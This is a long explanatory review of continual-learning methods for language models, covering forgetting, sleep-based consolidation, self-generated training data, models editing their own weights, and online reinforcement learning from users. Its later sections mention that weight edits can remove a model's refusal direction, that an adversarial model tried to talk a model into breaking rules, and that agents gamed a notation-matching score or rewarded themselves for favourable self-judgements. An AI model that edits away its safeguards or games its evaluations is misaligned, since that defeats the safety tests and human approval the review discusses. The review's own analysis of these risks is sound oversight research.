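Liu, Tan and colleagues also trained both models by reinforcement learning on three tasks for agents, including online shopping. Without the added procedures, each model lost only 1.47 points on earlier tasks. This fits *RL's Razor*, but it isn't a direct comparison because the tasks differed from the mathematics problems.

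Their approach could still help the invented group. A training example might present the overwriting method as a controlled experiment, where choosing reference sentences means choosing a control group. A model that already handles control groups well would then have less to learn, and might be more likely to choose suitable sums when it moves on from names.

### Eight methods on one model

These methods are hard to compare across papers that use different tasks and models. The Berkeley comparison *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE change the model's instructions or playbook. Supervised fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. Cartridges trains a small block of stored keys and values that the frozen model reads before each input. In-place test-time training temporarily changes weights for each input.

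The study measures forgetting and transfer from a table of accuracies. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, R(0, j) is the accuracy before any training, and there are K tasks, then

backward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σ from k=1 to K−1 of [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

forward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σ from k=2 to K of [R(k−1, k) − R(0, k)]

The following invented results for three tasks illustrate the formulas.

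| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| After task 1 | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| After task 2 | 56 | 70 | 32 |
| After task 3 | 50 | 66 | 65 |

By the end of training, the model scores 10 points lower on task 1 and 4 points lower on task 2 than it did right after training on each, so backward transfer averages −7. The model scored 4 points higher than the untrained model on task 2 just before training on it, and 2 points higher on task 3 just before training on that, so forward transfer averages 3.

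No method did best in all four of the study's settings.

| Setting | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|
| New domains: tool use, finance, biology | SDFT, "SDPO" | GEPA and ACE, which lost their gains |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | GRPO; GEPA on the changed facts only | SDFT, "SDPO" |
| Share prices after company reports | SDFT, "SDPO", Cartridges | GEPA, ACE, GRPO |
| Chains of web tasks | ACE and supervised fine-tuning, the only two tried | |

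Some of these labels are misleading. The paper cites Hübotter and colleagues for SDPO but describes the method as "sequential DPO". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. It lacks the central idea of the original SDPO, a teacher that takes feedback as input. The paper's results are therefore very weak evidence about Hübotter and colleagues' method.

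The study also changed SDFT by using the model from the previous stage as the teacher, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher changes gradually along with the student. This difference probably explains why the Berkeley paper treats SDFT as a method that favours stability, while *iSDFT* criticises the original for too much plasticity.

In the test of changed facts, each stage had 500 facts to learn, with 50 changed and 50 unchanged facts for testing. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved by an average of 1.6 points on changed facts, with no comparable drop on unchanged ones.

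The finding that SDFT corrupts stable facts is much less certain than it looks. Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a name or reorder a list, so the study's appendix repeats the test using only edits that change a fact, with partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this test, SDFT's score on stable facts stayed level with the untrained model's. But SDFT also failed to learn the changed facts, whereas GRPO and SDPO ended at about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 without training. These results better support the conclusion that this version of SDFT is slow to revise facts. This may be partly because each stage of training had only about 16 weight updates.

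In the financial test, the models read company reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether the share price would be higher or lower 30 days later. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed around 50%. GRPO got worse, probably because chance movements in the price rewarded bad reasoning. But each year had only 50 test reports. If the 62% comes from one year, as it seems to, that is about 31 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

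In the web tasks, each step depended on the one before. For example, an agent had to create an email label, rename it and then apply it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. No separate chains were held out for testing ACE, so the playbook may have contained advice about the test tasks. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step chains at first. After supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a larger, stronger model rather than its own, it completed 40.0% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

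The overall trade-off between keeping skills and replacing facts is believable, but the ranking of methods is less certain. Apart from the ACE runs on web tasks, the results come from one model with 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. SDFT's advantage in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests also reversed between 3 and 7 billion weights. The paper warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking. It also leaves out supervised fine-tuning with replay, which would have been a useful baseline.

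### Losing the ability to learn

The longest of these training sequences had six stages, but a system that kept learning research techniques for years might go through hundreds. Besides forgetting earlier material, a network trained on a long sequence can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

The two-weight model has forgotten task A when its weights are (0, 0.5), but its plasticity is intact. A single training step on A changes the weights to (0.25, 0.75) and brings the output back to 1. A network that has lost plasticity would need many more steps to relearn A, or would never relearn it.

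A network can lose some of its ability to learn as its units stop responding. Many networks contain units that add up their weighted inputs and output zero if the total is negative. If training pushes a unit's weights so far that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the result, so training stops adjusting them.

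*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024) drew wide attention to the problem. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks. With standard methods, the networks learned new tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values so that they can learn again.

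These networks were much smaller than today's language models and lacked their broad pretraining. It is unclear how many rounds of fine-tuning a large pretrained model could go through before having the same problem. A developer can avoid fine-tuning the same model repeatedly by going back to the original pretrained model each time and training it on all the experience collected so far. This also prevents one round of training from overwriting another, but the developer has to repeat all of that training whenever the system has something new to learn.

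## Methods for moving recent experience into the weights

A system that learns every day needs a place to store what it learns each day, and a way to move that into the weights with less compute than retraining on all its experience would take. Several recent designs for doing this are based on a theory of human memory.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain has two learning systems, because a single system that learned quickly would overwrite what it already knew. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular experiences. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. During sleep and rest the hippocampus reactivates recent memories, and the neocortex gradually absorbs them alongside older ones. This process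 is much like replay, partly because the theory drew on the failures of small artificial networks, including catastrophic forgetting.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new memories. The model's weights hold what it learned before its release and its context window holds current information, but nothing moves from the context window into the weights.

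The comparison fits the division of labour but not much else. A context window is exact but lasts only for the session, whereas the hippocampus keeps an imperfect record for weeks or longer, much like a notes file. People with amnesia can also learn some skills. Henry Molaison, the best-known patient, practised tracing a star he could see only in a mirror and improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having tried before. The brain evidently has ways of storing a skill that don't depend on the hippocampus, and a model with frozen weights lacks those too.

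### Training while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights in response to the input it is working on. Suppose a model has six worked cases and a new problem to solve. A program adds a small set of weights to the model and trains them to predict each case in turn from the other five. The model then answers the new problem using the added weights, and the program deletes them.

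Behrouz and colleagues report results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights on puzzles from an early ARC benchmark. In each puzzle, the model is given a few grids before and after some change and has to produce the result for a new grid. It solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its context window, and 10% with test-time training.

Other designs train continuously as the model reads. A layer has a small table of weights, W, that serves as its memory. For each token it computes a key k and a value v, as attention does. Instead of storing them separately, it changes W so that multiplying W by k gives something closer to v:

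W ← W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

This is an ordinary training step on a squared error, and η is the step size. If W starts at (0, 0), η is 1 and the values are single numbers, storing the value 3 under the key (1, 0) changes W to (3, 0), and the same key then retrieves 3. Storing the value 1 under the similar key (0.8, 0.6) changes W to (1.88, −0.84). The new key now retrieves 1, but the old one retrieves 1.88 instead of 3. So interference can affect a fast memory as well as a slow one. The fixed-size summary in *Kimi Linear* works in much the same way.

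Both kinds of test-time training normally reset the weights before the next input, so they help with the current problem but nothing accumulates. A developer could keep the changed weights, but training on later inputs would then overwrite them.

### Training data the model writes for itself

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in June 2025, makes lasting changes to a model's weights. A passage is poor training material because it usually states each fact only once, so SEAL has the model write its own study material, called a self-edit. This may restate the passage, draw conclusions from it or choose training settings. SEAL then fine-tunes the model using the self-edit. Given the group's page, the model might write questions and answers about why newspaper text gives misleading scores and what kind of reference sentences would suit sums.

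The model learns to write useful self-edits by reinforcement learning. It writes several for each passage, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each one. The copies then answer questions about the passage without seeing it. A self-edit gets a reward of 1 if the copy trained on it improved and 0 if it didn't. This takes a lot of compute because every trial requires a round of fine-tuning, and someone also has to supply the questions.

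In Behrouz and colleagues' comparison, a model answered 31.9% of questions about a passage correctly before any training. Fine-tuning on the passage raised this to only 33.4%, while SEAL raised it to 46.7%. SEAL also solved 72.5% of ARC puzzles, but the researchers tested it on only eight, which they had chosen to be solvable.

SEAL can evidently add facts, but there is weaker evidence that it can keep adding them. It scored 43.2% after training on 200 passages, all in a single training run. Behrouz and colleagues point out that making one self-edit after another risks catastrophic forgetting. The reinforcement learning does teach the model something like a technique, a way of studying that works on passages it hasn't seen, but people designed the task and supplied the grades.

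### Parts that update at different rates

Nested Learning is a Google approach that Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, dates to November 2025. It starts from the idea that an ordinary language model has only two extremes of memory, attention that takes in something new with every token and weights that stay fixed. Nested Learning replaces these two with a range of memories. Hope, the model built on this approach, adds a chain of blocks that each update at their own interval.

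Suppose the intervals are 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the first block takes a training step based on what it has just processed:

w ← w − η Σ ∇L

where ∇L is the direction that would increase the loss on a token, and the sum runs over the last 1,000 tokens. The third block does the same over 100,000 tokens, so it takes one step for every hundred of the first block's. A single odd sentence has little effect on a sum over so many tokens, whereas anything that keeps coming up has a larger one. When new text overwrites something in the first block, the slower blocks may still hold it.

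Behrouz and colleagues, who developed Hope, say this only postpones forgetting, because the model has to fit everything into the same number of weights. The updates also sometimes coincide. In the example, all three blocks change at every 100,000th token, so none preserves the previous state.

In tests with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights, Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods tested at sorting texts into categories when new categories keep arriving. However, the paper uses the name Hope both for the original model and for a version with sleep added, which makes it hard to tell how much each part contributed.

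### Google's sleep framework

The sleep framework gives a model regular periods in which it takes no new input. Behrouz and colleagues' paper came out in June 2026, and Google published a research post about it on 27 October. Sleep has two stages, which the paper calls memory consolidation and dreaming.

Consolidation happens just before a fast block's next update, because that update could erase what the block has learned. The program first calculates the fast block's new weights without installing them. It then sets up two versions of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is the current model, with its recent experience intact. The student has the new weights in its fast block and a small set of fresh weights in the next slower block.

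As in SDFT, the student writes text and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but only the fresh weights change. When the student is close enough to the teacher, the program installs the fast block's new weights and clears any temporary additions from earlier sleeps to make room for more. The teacher's extra knowledge is in its weights, whereas the teacher in SDFT gets it from an example it can read.

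Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way still imitated its teacher poorly. So they added an exercise in which the teacher writes a text, the program hides the ending, and the student has to supply it. The student's reward is

r = γm + (1 − γ)(1 − z/n)

where m is 1 if another model judges that the two endings mean the same and 0 if not, z is the number of changes needed to turn one ending into the other, and n is the length of the longer ending. If γ is 0.5 and an ending with the right meaning needs 20 changes in 100 tokens, the reward is 0.9. (If too many changes are needed, the second part counts as zero.)

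Dreaming builds on SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently learned, while the program switches on a randomly chosen part of the network that would normally stay off, to bring in unrelated knowledge and uncover connections. A filter keeps the material predicted to be most useful for training, plus a few random samples. The program then trains separate copies of the model on the selected material and rewards the samples that lead to improvement.

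The best evidence of accumulation comes from a test with two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang. After learning both in sequence, a model without sleep fell back almost to its original level. A version of Hope with three consolidation stages translated nearly as well as when it had learned each language separately. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning badly forgot at least one language. Learning a language is closer to learning a technique than memorizing a list of facts is, but a test with two languages is weak evidence of what would happen after fifty.

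On the questions about passages, the full framework scored 48.9%, about two points more than SEAL. Without dreaming, in which the model writes its own practice material, the framework scored 35.7%, so most of the improvement came from that material. With 200 passages, the framework led SEAL by three points, or about 29 of the 974 questions.

The framework also raised the score of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 73.8% to 79.2%. Without the fresh weights, the model still scored 78.2%. That difference of one percentage point is about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test, and mathematics practice isn't a good test of memory.

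Search Engine Journal notes that Google has not said how much computing power a sleep uses or whether it will use the method in products, and that nobody outside the team has replicated the results. Additions also accumulate in the slowest block because, unlike the faster blocks, it cannot pass on what it has learned and be cleared. In practice, the developer builds in the spare weights for these additions from the start and leaves them switched off, so a system that learned for long enough would run out of them.

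For the invented group, the main worry would be the quality of what the model rehearses. If the model had wrongly learned that newspaper text makes good reference sentences, consolidation would preserve that mistake as reliably as a correct rule. Dreaming would help only if the mistake showed up in the measure of improvement, and the group took months to find a measure where it did.

### Editing the weights directly

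All the methods so far use training to determine how each weight should change. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT described an alternative they call weight-space programming, in which a language model examines another network's weights and writes new values itself.

Their main example was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, 85 of its first 96 answers hit the 32,768-token limit. GPT-6 Astra could run code on the small model's weights and test it on practice problems, using up to 50 forward passes. It traced the repetition to a signal from two layers and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

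| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Mathematics answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The share of answers that Qwen finished rose from 7% to about 67% (last row), which explains most of the other rows, because the model could get far more answers right without knowing any more mathematics. The edit was an impressive repair of Qwen's failure to finish its answers. The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom repeats itself, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

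It is also unclear how much of the repair depended on Astra's diagnosis. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, point out that the MIT group did not compare the edit with random edits of the same size. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises a similar doubt: a model may find a successful edit by searching rather than by understanding the network. Fazl Barez of Oxford University told Hindustan Times that Astra probably had this ability only because its training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

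Koltcov and colleagues had an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edit a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, and used random edits as a control. On differential equations, the agent raised the score by up to 2.5 times by changing at most 0.0084% of the weights, but the share of correct solutions didn't change. The score measured how closely the model's notation matched a reference answer, and the edit had only improved that match.

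The second task came closer to adding a skill. The same model had to sort Reddit comments into seven categories of emotion. The agent worked from 2,100 labelled comments, and the model's score on hidden comments rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451, where 1 is perfect. A standard fitting procedure that changed the same weights scored 0.424, so the agent's main contribution was choosing which weights to change.

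Astra has also written small networks from scratch. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes one with 20,486 weights that plays a version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote it in a single reply, without running any code. It scored 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. So a model can turn some of what it knows into working weights, at least for a tiny network and a familiar game. Doing this for a newly learned research technique in a large language model would be much harder.

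### A model that edits itself

The model with 27 billion weights that edited itself was Qwen3.5-27B. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave it access to its own weights and to its graded answers to practice problems. It could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, with and without its latest edit. The software supplied a formula for weakening a signal:

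W ← W − α u uᵀW

Here W is a table of weights that a layer uses to write its output, u is a direction (a list of numbers with length 1), and α is the fraction to remove. If the layer writes (5, 0) before the edit and u is (0.6, 0.8), the output contains 3 units of u. With α at 0.05, the edit removes 0.15 units and the layer writes (4.91, −0.12).

In one session, the model found that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its activations for finished and unfinished answers and used the difference as the vector u. Its first edits, to late layers, made performance worse, but removing 5% of the signal at layer 8 helped. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

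The best edit came from a later series of eight sessions and raised accuracy to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to a setting that affects how quickly certain layers' running summary of the text fades. Faster fading may have helped the model escape from loops, such as one answer in which the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times.

Fan and colleagues say that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and the other three produced gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. But each session began from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on one another. Three unrelated gains would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. The researchers suggest letting the edited model run the next session on itself, which would test whether gains accumulate.

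They also tested repair more directly. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with strong noise, and the copy then solved nothing. The intact model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupted, found a weight 1,397 times larger than is typical for its table. It capped the extreme values in that table and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged table would have restored accuracy to 55.0%. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights all failed at both tasks.

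Much like the newcomer in the invented group, the 27-billion-weight model looked for a cause, tested its idea and changed course when the result was bad. But the edit to its weights recorded none of this. Its discovery that late layers were the wrong place to start was in the context window, and the edit only affected how its answers ended. The session is therefore decent evidence that a fixed model can carry out a research technique, but it provides no evidence that the model can store one in its weights.

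### Testing a model that keeps changing

Yejin Choi's warning about safety tests applies to all these methods, since each changes the weights that a provider tested before release. The number of weights changed is a poor predictor of how far the old test results still hold. Changing 0.016% of the weights roughly tripled the small Qwen model's score for following instructions, and an edit that the 9-billion-weight version made to itself cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

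An edit could also unintentionally weaken safety training. Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that removing one direction from a model's internal numbers can largely stop it refusing harmful requests. The 27-billion-weight model used the same kind of operation to make its answers finish. According to The Rio Times, Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not safety. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that current models cannot patch a large language model precisely enough to avoid damaging its other abilities.

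Fan and colleagues propose that every self-edited model should pass a safety and performance evaluation and be approved by a person before use. They add that each edit is a short program, which people can read and undo. This is an advantage over ordinary training, but a reviewer who reads that a setting rose by 0.5 in many layers still can't tell how the change affects the model's refusals. New weights from a sleep phase come with even less explanation, so the reviewer has to rely on tests.

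A test must be large to reliably catch rare failures. Suppose an update makes a model give a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 requests of some kind. A test with 300 such requests would miss this about 74% of the time, and one with 3,000 would still miss it about 5% of the time. A provider could run a short test after every update and a full evaluation at longer intervals, and limit what the model may do between full evaluations.

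It would also need to compare each version with the one it originally approved. If 50 updates each lower a score by 0.2 points, the total loss is 10 points, but a 500-question test would hardly detect any single drop. The questions need replacing from time to time, because a system that keeps only the updates that pass will eventually keep some that passed by luck.

Another safeguard is to check the lessons before they enter the weights. Search Engine Journal makes this point about false facts, which are easy to correct while they are in temporary memory. Removing one fact from the weights afterwards, without harming the rest, is an unsolved problem. The same is probably true of a bad research habit. A colleague who read the group's notes could delete the advice about newspaper text in a minute. After consolidation, the surest remedy would be to restore a saved copy of the old weights, which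 would also lose every good lesson learned since.

Human approval would be hardest if every customer had a separate copy that kept learning. A thousand copies with nightly updates would produce 365,000 versions a year, far more than anyone could review. A provider might instead collect lessons from all the copies, train one shared update and test that thoroughly. Companies already release models in much the same way, but with more time between releases.

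## Learning from the feedback that research provides

An AI system that forgot nothing would still have to find out which of its decisions were good. A programming agent can run tests and learn within seconds whether its code works. Feedback in research is seldom as clear. The invented group worked with misleading scores for months before it knew anything was wrong.

### Few results, late and noisy

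If an experiment takes a week, a researcher gets about 50 results a year. A bad decision in January may go unnoticed until June, when other work already depends on it. Chance also affects the results, as in the Berkeley comparison, where bad reasoning was probably rewarded when it led to lucky guesses about share prices.

Even when a result is clear, a learner still has to work out which decision caused it, a problem called credit assignment. One of the group's experiments involves dozens of decisions about names, reference sentences, parts and code, and a failure with no further detail counts equally against all of them. Standard reinforcement learning has the same weakness because it uses one reward to raise or lower the probability of every token in an attempt. It needs many attempts before the effects of irrelevant tokens cancel out.

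Suppose that short names raise the chance of a usable result from 10% to 20%. An experimenter who only counted passes and failures would need about 200 experiments with short names and 200 with long ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 50 experiments a year, those 400 would take eight years.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt, and current training methods are much less sample-efficient than people. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while GRPO has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, according to *The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay. Developers can run that many attempts at mathematics problems, but they can't repeat a week-long experiment a thousand times.

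### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a learner can get from such results. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an experiment succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 10%, this is about 0.47 bits. A success carries 3.32 bits because it is surprising, but a failure carries only 0.15, and nine results in ten are failures. Fifty such experiments carry 23.5 bits.

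That is enough to pick out one of about 11 million equally likely possibilities, but a method with 24 independent yes-or-no choices has about 17 million versions. If noise makes one verdict in ten wrong, each experiment provides only 0.21 bits about the true result, and all 50 together provide less than 11 bits.

A colleague's written critique can carry far more information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token for most of pretraining. At that rate, a critique of 100 words, or about 133 tokens, carries 400 bits. Many of those bits concern the colleague's choice of words rather than the experiment, so fewer are useful. But just naming the one mistaken decision out of 32 provides 5 bits, as much as 33 failed experiments.

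The usual estimate, from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, is that reinforcement learning provides about one bit of information per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Writing those tokens takes a model much more computing time than reading the same number.

Reinforcement learning still works, probably because a pretrained model can already do most of what the task requires. The reward only has to make some existing behaviours more common, which takes far less information than learning them from scratch. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to training software, therefore recommends adding fewer weights for reinforcement learning than for other fine-tuning.

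The limit of 23.5 bits applies only to a learner that discards everything except the verdict. The group's program also prints a score for every part it tests. If it tests 50 parts, and each score is equally likely to fall into any of eight ranges, one run provides 150 bits. When "Bartholomew" spoils the averages, a learner with the full record can see that the failures all involve long names, not just that the run failed. SDPO uses this kind of evidence when its teacher receives an error message as input.

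A learner can also choose more informative experiments. If the newcomer with a score of 0.02 thinks it equally likely that the part is idle or that another part is compensating for it, overwriting both parts together gives her a full bit, enough to decide between the two explanations. So 50 results a year can be enough for someone who already has a short list of plausible causes and looks at more than the verdict.

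### Patel's saxophone pupils and Greenblatt's reply

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone to pupils who get hardly any firsthand feedback. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. When she fails, the teacher improves the notes for the pupil after her. Patel thinks no child would ever learn to play this way, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

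Patel acknowledges that developers can fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, but doesn't think this resembles how people learn. His video editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and nobody had to build a training environment for each part of their job. A smarter model might turn his general comments into practice problems for itself, but Patel expects this to be very hard and doubts that it would work for every kind of task and feedback.

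The comparison is too pessimistic about the overwriting method. An AI agent can run dozens of experiments in a session and adjust after each one, rather than being sent away after one mistake, and it doesn't start the next session as a beginner. Patel's argument is stronger for recognising when a score looks wrong, because that skill is harder to put into notes.

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on the essay that reinforcement learning could work much more like human learning. His best guess is that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, then changing their behaviour efficiently in response. They may hear this from a colleague or judge it themselves, and an AI could train on both kinds of feedback. Greenblatt says AIs are worse than people at this because they learn less from each update and judge their own work less reliably, especially when training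 rewards them for a favourable judgement. He sees both as differences of degree that are already shrinking. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough.

Suppose the invented group tried this, and its model trained itself whenever it judged that an experiment had gone well. If the model used newspaper text for the reference sentences, many parts would get high scores and the results would look like discoveries. The model would then reward itself for using newspaper text, and better sample efficiency would make it learn this mistake sooner.

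Reliable self-assessment therefore seems the more serious of the two problems for research. Greenblatt may still be right that models differ from people only in degree, since the group's human members made the same mistake for months. They could give a model a better signal by rewarding it for correct answers on small networks whose parts have known functions. But someone has to devise and build that test, which is the kind of work Patel said his editors never needed.

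### Training a model on one scientific problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used a method called TTT-Discover to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the problem it was trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 attempted solutions, a program scored them, and training adjusted a small set of added weights. Each run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

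Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt the weight

w = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR)

where R is the attempt's reward and a larger β favours the best attempts more strongly. Training makes attempts with a weight above 1 more likely and the others less likely. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3 and β is 2, their weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60. Training then discourages the attempt that scored 2, although ordinary reinforcement learning would treat it as average and leave it alone.

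The software also keeps old solutions and returns them to the model to improve. It gives priority to those that have led to the best results so far, with a bonus for good solutions that the model has rarely tried to develop.

The table shows one result from each field. Paul Erdős posed the problem in the first row in 1955. It is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between their members occurs too often. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Denoising means removing measurement errors from data on gene activity in single cells.

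| Measure | Best human result | 25,600 attempts without training | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Denoising score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

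The method fell short of an earlier AI result on one mathematical inequality, matched the best known answers for packing circles into a square, and failed to beat the best human entry in another kernel contest. In the geometry contest, it started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth on its own.

Further runs on the kernel problem tested training and the reuse of old solutions separately and together. With neither, the best kernel took 5,352 microseconds. Training alone reduced this only to 5,274, while reuse alone reduced it to 2,061 and the two together to 1,203. So the changes to the weights mattered, but only when the model could build on its earlier work. Training for the average reward instead, still with reuse, reduced the time only to 1,986.

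The rewards were unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a mathematical bound or time a kernel, and partial progress earns partial credit, which gives the learner more information than a pass or fail. The denoising score measures success less directly. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed that result, warned that better scores on such measures don't always lead to new biological insights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that the method currently works only with continuous rewards, and that the most important future work is extending it to sparse, pass-or-fail and uncheckable ones.

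The invented group would have trouble using TTT-Discover. If the group rewarded high scores, training would probably lead the model back to newspaper text. Rewarding the share of parts identified correctly in small test networks would be much safer, but 25,600 experiments lasting an hour each would take almost three years on one machine. TTT-Discover is also designed to find one solution rather than to produce a model that is better at the next problem. TTT-Discover is therefore good evidence that weight updates can help with research, but weaker evidence that a system could build up techniques this way.

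### Learning from each situation once

Many real situations can't be repeated. An agent that sends a customer a bad reply, for example, can't go back and try a different one. GRPO is unsuitable here because it compares several attempts at the same task. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns from single attempts while the model is in use. It stores each attempt with its reward, trains on stored attempts in the background and loads the new weights into the running model.

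They tested it on Qwen3-8B with 100 conversations, each tried once. The model had to obey several complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. An automatic verifier checked whether it complied. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved, so the task kept changing. The table gives success rates in percent. "Future conversations" are those the model had not yet seen, and forgetting is the average drop from the best earlier score.

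| Method | Future conversations | All conversations at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | | 27.2 | |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, trained on rewards | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO, trained on rewards | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO, trained on text feedback | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

If each conversation gives one pass or fail, the whole sequence carries at most 100 bits, yet PPO raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. Evidently, a small amount of information can produce a large improvement when the model already has most of the ability. SDPO did far better with the same number of conversations, which is consistent with text carrying more information than a reward.

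Reusing old attempts also mattered. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the system kept each attempt available for more updates, up to 25. At 50 updates, training became unstable because the model had changed too much since making the attempts. SDPO could tolerate 50, which may explain part of its lead.

These results cover a single task and a small model. Fallah and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by hand, which a system that really had only one try at each situation couldn't do. And a program could easily check whether a reply broke a rule, but no comparable program could have shown the group that newspaper text was misleading.

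### Cursor's training on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, benefits instead from having a very large number of users. Its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

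0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model seems to have learned mainly when to suggest nothing, which is useful to a programmer and somewhat resembles knowing when a technique doesn't apply.

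In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for larger programming jobs. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say that each round takes about five hours and turns billions of tokens from user sessions into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the new model and releases it if the results are good. Cursor measured modest improvements in its own comparison on live users. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

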